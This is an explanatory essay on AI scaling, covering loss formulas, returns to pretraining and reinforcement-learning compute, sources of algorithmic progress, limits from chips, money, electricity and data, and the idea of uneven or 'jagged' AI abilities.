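On the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is a floor that more compute cannot lower and only 0.157 can be removed. Using 49 times the compute would halve the 0.157, which lowers the whole loss by 4 per cent. Kaplan's formula has no floor and predicts a fall of 18 per cent for the same increase in compute, so the table does not show that returns are far better than Kaplan thought. On Hoffmann's original figures, no amount of compute could halve the loss of a model already below 3.38, which is twice the floor of 1.69.

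Both formulas can describe small models because a curve approaching a floor looks nearly straight over a limited range. Where about a third of the loss lies above the floor, Hoffmann's curve has the same slope that Kaplan measured, and it gets flatter closer to the floor.

The floor is an extrapolation, and correcting the fit raised it by 0.12. That is most of the 0.157 that Chinchilla supposedly had left, so nobody can say with much confidence how much loss larger models could still remove. The advice to increase parameters and text together is better supported. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other teams that reached roughly the same result, though one found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

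Extrapolation is still easy to get wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's formula and Hoffmann's. When its formula and Hoffmann's were both fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs from one data set, its error on the most distant runs was about a sixth of Hoffmann's. When they were fitted to the full set, the two were almost equally accurate at that distance.

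### From loss to ability

The floor under the loss does not set a limit on ability. A model that reached it would predict text as well as possible, and so better than people do. But none of the formulas has a term for proving theorems or running a business, and a 4 per cent fall in the loss might matter very little or a great deal. In Branwen's pronoun example, learning a skill that every reader has lowers the loss only slightly.

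The compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grew about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. By Kaplan's formula, an increase of that size only halves the loss. Yet GPT-1, by Amodei's account, did not generalise well beyond fiction, while GPT-4 could hold a conversation on almost any subject. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had many abilities that their makers discovered only when the public tried the models.

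Researchers call an ability "emergent" if smaller models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. They disagree about whether these jumps are real, because the scoring method can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

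| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The figures in the left-hand column could rise smoothly from one model to the next while those in the right-hand column stayed near zero and then rose sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each one correctly has about a 90 per cent chance of getting none right, so the test would probably miss the little ability it has.

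If this explanation is right, nothing special happens inside the model when its score jumps, and a finer test would have shown the improvement earlier. That is a good reason to distrust a graph that suddenly turns upwards. It is less help in making a forecast, because the right-hand column is often the one that matters, as it is for a proof, which fails if a single step is false. To predict the jump from smaller models, a researcher needs to know what the steps are, how often the model gets each one right, and whether its errors are independent. Researchers can work this out for long multiplication, but nobody has a list of the steps for managing a hospital.

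The scoring explanation need not cover every case. If a model cannot do one of the ten steps at all, partial credit will show nine successes and one failure, and there may be a real jump when a larger model learns the missing step. Researchers have to examine each ability separately to tell whether a jump comes from the scoring or from the model.

### Very poor returns, or steady ones

Ord thinks the returns to computing power are very poor. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had halved the error by using a million times as much compute. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, he said, and the halving after that would probably be "game over".

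His figure is Kaplan's, so it applies to the whole loss. He spoke of halving the error "that's remaining", which could suggest the error above the floor. For that error the figure would be far too pessimistic, since a millionfold increase in compute would remove roughly nine tenths of it. The objection still holds, because each further halving requires multiplying an already larger amount of compute by the same large factor. Better algorithms that cut the necessary compute to a third do so at every point on the curve, but they do not make the curve steeper.

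In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, Ord accepts that compute brings steady gains. But he objects that they come from exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever and may be hiding fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms.

A defender of scaling can accept all the arithmetic and reply that Ord measures ability on the wrong scale. On many tests, the success rate stays near zero as compute grows, then climbs and levels off near 100 per cent. The climb is close to a straight line if the horizontal axis counts powers of ten. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has odds of 1 to 4. After one tenfold increase its odds are even, and after another they are 4 to 1,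 which is 80 per cent. On this view, the natural measure of ability is the logarithm of compute, and because compute has grown exponentially, ability has risen by a similar amount each year.

This makes sense of the million-to-one halving, which is six tenfold steps, each with a noticeable gain. It is weaker evidence that ability really is logarithmic in compute. Test writers pick questions that are hard but not impossible for current models, and replace the test when models pass it. Any fixed test must also show shrinking gains as scores approach 100 per cent. Curves of this general shape would therefore probably appear whether the underlying progress was fast or slow. One could also relabel the ability scale so that the same data show acceleration, and the test scores would not rule that out. Choosing between scales requires something outside the tests, such as the value of the work that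 each step makes possible.

The logarithmic reply also holds only while compute keeps multiplying. If a developer starts with one unit and adds nine every year, the first year takes it from 1 to 10, a full tenfold step. The second year takes it from 10 to 19, which is only 0.28 of a step, and the third adds 0.17. Ord and his critics can therefore agree about the curve and still disagree about how much a step is worth and how many more steps anyone can afford.

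GPT-4.5 was a test of this because it used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Ord judged that it had climbed about half of one benchmark, slower progress than he had expected, and contrasted this with the excitement when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. But earlier GPT models were roughly a hundredfold apart in compute, so a tenfold increase is only half a step, and the logarithmic view also predicts a smaller gain. The comparison is loose because, as Ord says, benchmarks come and go as models improve. Elsewhere in the collection, Ord predicts that extra compute will soon do substantially less to improve AI. David Manheim replied that pretraining might not have reached its limit, and that synthetic data and reinforcement learning could still bring significant improvements.

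### Returns to reinforcement learning

Companies have since put much of their additional training compute into reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Ord estimates the returns in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, and for later models. The o1 graphs show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Using 100 times the compute at run time raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At the second rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning.

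Each tenfold increase in run-time compute multiplied the odds of success by four, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doubled them. In a later graph for o1 and o3 together, the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. That is slightly better than doubling the odds with each tenfold increase, so the data Ord had support his reading.

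He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT model to the next. Earlier work had found that using 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the run-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as run-time compute for the same gain, so matching the jump would take about a million times the reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain than the figure of 10,000. One of the two estimates behind the first conversion comes from programs that play board games, and he calls the result an educated guess.

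Increasing reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first, because companies had done so little of it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9 per cent. If it already costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. For another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one that held them, and use five years of the world's electricity. He thought there was room for another factor of 10 or 100. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only 10.

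Returns may be low partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, it learns something from every token, perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on a task that it can only pass or fail, it may write 10,000 tokens, or a million, and receive at most a single bit. It averages a full bit only if it has an even chance of passing. If it passes 1 per cent of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. In an essay for Oxford Martin AIGI, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computing than pretraining. He adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, that partial credit could supply more information, and that knowing whether a solution worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of an internet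 comment.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too thin to support a figure like 10,000, which comes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Ord partly answers this by reproducing a later version of the graphs that marks the relative amounts of compute. Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in compute improved scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with an older one, though the study was on a far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

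If a better method doubled the slope, the number of tenfold steps would halve, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000. But that improvement would come from the method, so it would not show that computing power was enough by itself.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with more run-time compute, adding that compute is often cheaper than more training. It adds that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve tasks that no amount of run-time compute would have solved. For those tasks, training is the better choice even when it is expensive.

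The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly after a model first reaches it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens and cost about a third as much to run, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that have learned to imitate larger ones. This fall in cost answers Ord's worry that strong models will stay expensive to run, but it does not show how much the next tenfold increase in training would improve the strongest model. Outsiders can seldom check that, because companies usually keep their training curves confidential.

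Reinforcement learning may also bring narrower gains than pretraining. Pretraining covers nearly every subject people write about, so when a larger run improved benchmark scores, it tended to improve untested abilities too. Reinforcement learning concentrates on tasks that a company can score automatically and cares enough about to train on. Ord therefore thinks that benchmark gains have become a poorer guide to the models' other abilities.

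## How much progress computing power explains, and how long it can grow

Companies keep their training curves confidential, but we can still use public information to try to estimate roughly where AI progress has come from. Such an estimate is relevant to the most moderate version of the claim, that computing power is the main driver of progress while people keep improving the methods. If that is right, how far AI gets depends heavily on how long the supply of computing power can keep growing.

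### Dividing the credit

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms account for 45 per cent of this growth, spending for 38 per cent and hardware for 17 per cent. Computing power, which combines hardware and spending, contributes slightly more than algorithms, at 55 per cent, mostly because companies bought more of it.

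The figures for hardware and spending are fairly solid. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these increases would raise training compute about fivefold a year, which matches the growth for the largest language models since 2020.

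The figure for algorithms is much less reliable. Researchers estimate how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same score as an older one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers choose a score and plot how the compute needed to reach it fell over time. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd, such as 30,000-fold a year. Fitting a statistical model uses more of the data but requires doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's own papers relies on the assumption that all companies had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that true growth may be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

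Ho's best guess, with every stage of training included, is about tenfold a year, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Using 10 instead of 3 in the calculation lowers computing power's share of the growth from 55 to 36 per cent. Across his range, the share runs from 25 to 66 per cent. These figures are too uncertain to show that computing power has been the main driver.

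### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Dividing progress this way also assumes that the factors are independent, but some algorithms help more on bigger computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. It did little for small models, which had memory to spare, but became important as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, has helped models of all sizes.

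Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how common such scale-dependent algorithms are. They trained three kinds of small model, the largest with only 29 million parameters. The first was a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The second was a Transformer without several refinements introduced since 2017. The third was an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

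At a small scale, most of the individual changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, they cut it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The refinements made since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell.

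Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 training run. At that size, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann's team recommended contributed 3.7, and all the other changes they counted contributed 2.6 combined. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most algorithmic progress to the accumulation of many small improvements.

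If the larger gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on what researchers compare new models with. Suppose companies keep training the same kind of modern Transformer in runs that grow about fourfold a year. Without any new invention, the models would become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but would not become more efficient compared with ordinary Transformers trained at the same scale. Part of the 3 in Genewein's calculation may therefore be an effect of the extra spending, which the calculation has already counted. But the same spending would have produced less progress without the Transformer, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the spending and the Transformer.

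The extrapolation is long because the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on data. They may also have understated how much depends on scale, because they assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that gain grows with the size of the run. Their estimates differ, with a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP in one and a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ in the other.

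Forethought, a research organisation, also compares two figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, which continued the extrapolation to 2025. When compute grew as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the 155-fold gain came mostly from one invention, the Transformer.

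Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the distortion is probably small in the companies' own measurements. He illustrates the distortion with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts brings a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A company that adopted it early but measured the benefit years later, after a huge increase in compute, would greatly overestimate how much it had helped on the original hardware.

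Davidson guesses that companies instead compare new algorithms with fairly recent ones. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should also use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5×. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the 2025 and 2026 models.

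Davidson wants companies to publish the figures that would test his guess. Even if he is right, his argument does not justify the public estimates that compare today's models with those of 2012, and Genewein's factor of 3 is based partly on such estimates. Scale can also affect which algorithms people find. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small experiment, so a company short of compute might discard it.

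### An old recipe on today's hardware

Researchers also count better training data as algorithmic progress. Ho thinks the data may matter more than the algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

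Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. Making both changes reduced it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. The 2019 data set, OpenWebText, contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 set started from a scrape of the whole internet, and its makers used a trained program to select the pages most likely to help a model.

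These were small models, and careful selection may matter less for large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for useless data, while a large one may do better when trained on everything that could conceivably be useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. A benchmark of easy questions in English may also miss what other kinds of data contribute. Models trained on *The Pile*, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored lower on it than models trained on OpenWebText.

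Some data improvements also depend on computing power used earlier. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

An old training recipe would limit what today's hardware could achieve. If Gundlach's extrapolation holds, an LSTM would still improve with more compute, but ten times the hardware would help it only about as much as five times would help a Transformer. A recipe from 2019 would already include the Transformer, so its data would be a bigger handicap than its design. The largest publicly known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens. OpenWebText has about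 9 billion, so training would have to repeat the whole dataset about 4,500 times.

The run might also fail before it finished, because in very large runs the changes to the parameters can suddenly become enormous, or the computer can run out of memory. Patel and Han therefore think that model research mainly made much larger amounts of compute usable, and that their 3.7-fold figure misses this. If so, progress since 2019 needed the hardware, but it also needed better methods and more text to put that hardware to full use.

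### GPT-5 and the missing compute

GPT-5 seems to show progress without more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, like those between earlier GPT models, would bring it to 10²⁷ FLOP.

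GPT-4.5 did not show that scaling had stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve performance, using new techniques for teaching models to reason. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, while a model trained with the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because competitors were catching up.

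GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of those large runs produced models that were no better than smaller competitors. Meanwhile, progress sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

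But the final training run is only part of the compute that goes into a model. Epoch AI has found that final runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and attributes 18 months of gains to later training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

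GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that the best model need not have the biggest training run. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that total compute drives progress, because the experiments that produced the better training recipe used a great deal of compute. The improvement also depended on people choosing which experiments to run.

There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026. Before its release, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, from 2025. Many older estimates are rough. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

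### Money and chips

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but cannot rule out chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If one company's compute grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year. A company that started with an eighth of the total would need all of it after three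 years.

Money might run out sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's annual bill from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find other investors.

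Chipmakers may not be able to supply all the chips customers can pay for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit. The processors themselves were not scarce. The total computing power shipped can still jump when a better design arrives. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled, though the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent.

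Arithmetic speed also understates some of the growth. Agents read and write large amounts of stored data, so they depend heavily on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This helps agents reason for longer and run in more copies, but training capacity did not necessarily grow as fast.

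### Electricity and construction

In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times as large after four years. If chips became no more efficient, they would need about 400 gigawatts in 2030, or about 80 times what New York City uses. More efficient chips would need less, but their efficiency would have to rise 2.5-fold a year to keep electricity demand from growing.

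Even a company that has the chips and the money needs about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, so companies must already be planning most of the sites that will open by the end of 2028. The largest data centre now operating, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

From August 2024 to mid-2026, the computing power of the largest AI site doubled every seven months. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of planned sites, the next one larger than Colossus 2 should open in October 2027, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If so, the record will have doubled about every ten months since July 2026. These plans could slip, and companies could add sites they have not yet made public. They can also spread a training run across several sites, so the largest site does not strictly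 limit the largest run.

The computing power used in training runs has also grown because companies let the runs go on longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and warns that this lengthening may end around 2027. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so beyond a certain length a company would do better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and algorithms. Losing a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would slow a fivefold yearly increase to about threefold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

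### Running short of text

More compute helps pretraining only if there is suitable text to train on. The rule is that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. A run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would therefore need roughly 400 trillion tokens. Companies may want even more. Patel and Han say that some frontier models are trained on far more text than the rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run.

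A hundredfold increase in computing power does not lead people to write ten times as much. Most of the data improvements that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better parts of the same web archive, and selection can improve a fixed collection only a limited number of times. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a forum post that shares an essay by Beren Millidge, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then be slower than people expect.

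Models can write new text, and developers already use a lot of it. But Patel and Han did not test whether adding such text to the training data makes models worse. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get past the data shortage fairly smoothly by letting AI systems learn from interacting with simulations and the real world. Companies could then use computing power to produce more data, at least in fields where a program or an experiment can separate good attempts from bad ones.

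Data about work might also be scarce. If an AI system needed millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this possibility and others, and concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration in AI but not stop it.

### If the growth slows

Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade if present trends hold. They think it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. Growth in compute could also continue at a lower rate.

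If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. If growth then slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, the yearly gain from compute would fall to 43 per cent of what it had been, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and that of 2 is 0.30. A hundredfold increase, about the difference between one early GPT model and the next, would take 6.6 years instead of 2.9.

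The table shows how four years of growth in compute, at different rates, would change the success rate of a model that now succeeds at 20 per cent of some set of tasks. It assumes that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by four and that nothing else improves.

| Yearly growth in compute | Growth over four years | Tenfold steps | Success rate after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
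| 5-fold | 625-fold | 2.8 | 92% |
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 1.6 | 69% |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 1.2 | 57% |

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, they would partly offset the slowdown. With a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, growth in effective compute would drop from 15-fold to sixfold a year, and the yearly gain would fall to 66 per cent of its former size. With Ho's tenfold improvement, it would fall to 77 per cent. But if the apparent progress in algorithms came entirely from using existing ones in larger runs, it would slow along with compute, and the yearly gain would be back at 43 per cent.

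Even if spending stopped growing, existing abilities could become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive feats, but the lower cost would not make new ones possible. The fourfold rate may also depend on the most advanced models continuing to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the improvement in running costs to distillation, in which small models learn by imitating large ones, and they can learn only so much this way if the large ones stop getting better.

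## Uneven intelligence, and whether ability is one quantity

Forecasts like these treat ability as a single quantity that rises with computing power. The argument from uneven abilities requires several abilities that can vary separately, because otherwise a system could not be ahead of people in one and behind them in another. The evidence seems mixed. AI systems have very odd combinations of strengths and weaknesses by human standards. Yet a model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on most others, as one would expect if all the scores depended on a single quantity.

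### What makes a profile uneven

Whether a system counts as uneven depends on which abilities are measured and which people it is compared with. Its result for each ability is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a result of +2 puts the system ahead of about 98 per cent of people, and −2 puts it behind about 98 per cent. The average of the results is the system's overall level, and the spread between them is its unevenness. A system at +6 in one ability and −4 in another has the same overall level as a system at +1 in both. Uneven intelligence means being far above human level in some abilities and below it in others, as the first system is.

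Whether a model surpasses humans can depend on which people it is compared with. A model that answers 60 per cent of a set of specialist chemistry questions correctly might score far above adults in general but below chemists. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests 13 cognitive functions. The best model outscored all three groups of people on nine of them. On the other four, at least one group did as well or better, so the result may depend on the group chosen.

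An AI is narrow if it can attempt only a few kinds of task, and uneven if it does some tasks much better than others. Deep Blue could not attempt a translation, whereas a chatbot will attempt almost anything that people can put into words. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, see no sharp line between narrow and general intelligence, because every intelligence, including human intelligence, is narrow in some ways.

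Unevenness also differs from unreliability. A model that gets nine in ten long multiplications right and makes random errors on the rest has one imperfect ability, and a second attempt will often fix the mistake. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) deals with a more troublesome pattern, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Its average accuracy may be high, but that is little help to someone who can't tell which questions it will get wrong.

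People's abilities are uneven too. A fine violinist may be a poor cook. But about 95 per cent of people fall within two standard deviations of the average on any one ability. A machine can be far above that range in one ability and far below it in another. The closest human parallel is savant syndrome, in which someone with a disability has an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date.

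### From Moravec's paradox to "strange intelligence"

Computers' abilities were uneven before language models existed. In the 1980s, Moravec noted that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, though it is a paradox only if we assume that whatever people find hard is hard in itself. His image of a slowly flooding landscape came from the same observation.

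Moravec's easy and hard tasks looked different from each other, but a language model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) showed this in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the design and results. The researchers first measured how well each consultant worked without help, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

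One exercise was to think up a new product and plan how to sell it. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more subtasks, worked about 25 per cent faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Those in the lower half on the initial test improved by 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for those in the upper half.

The other exercise was a brand strategy case, in which the right answer depended on combining figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent for those who also had the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hints in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

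Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier". The percentages are for GPT-4, which is now an old model, so they don't describe current ones. They also describe people working with a model, so the second result reflects misplaced trust as well as the model's weakness. Two exercises can show that the frontier is uneven, but not how uneven it is across the rest of consulting.

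The usual name for the pattern, "jagged intelligence", came a year later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a July 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy used the term to describe how the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and still struggle with "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that had just picked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the consultants experiment, pointed him to the earlier phrase, and Karpathy said he might have come across it.

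In April 2025, Mollick went further and suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "Jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system at least as good as people at most mental tasks. He argued that these models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that users often needed human expertise to find out where to rely on them.

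The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some respects and well below human level in others. Many people expect AI to progress from narrow AI to human level and then to superintelligence. Schneider's main worry, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel share, is that someone waiting for a machine that behaves just like a person may miss one that is far more capable in its own way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a machine a "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people.

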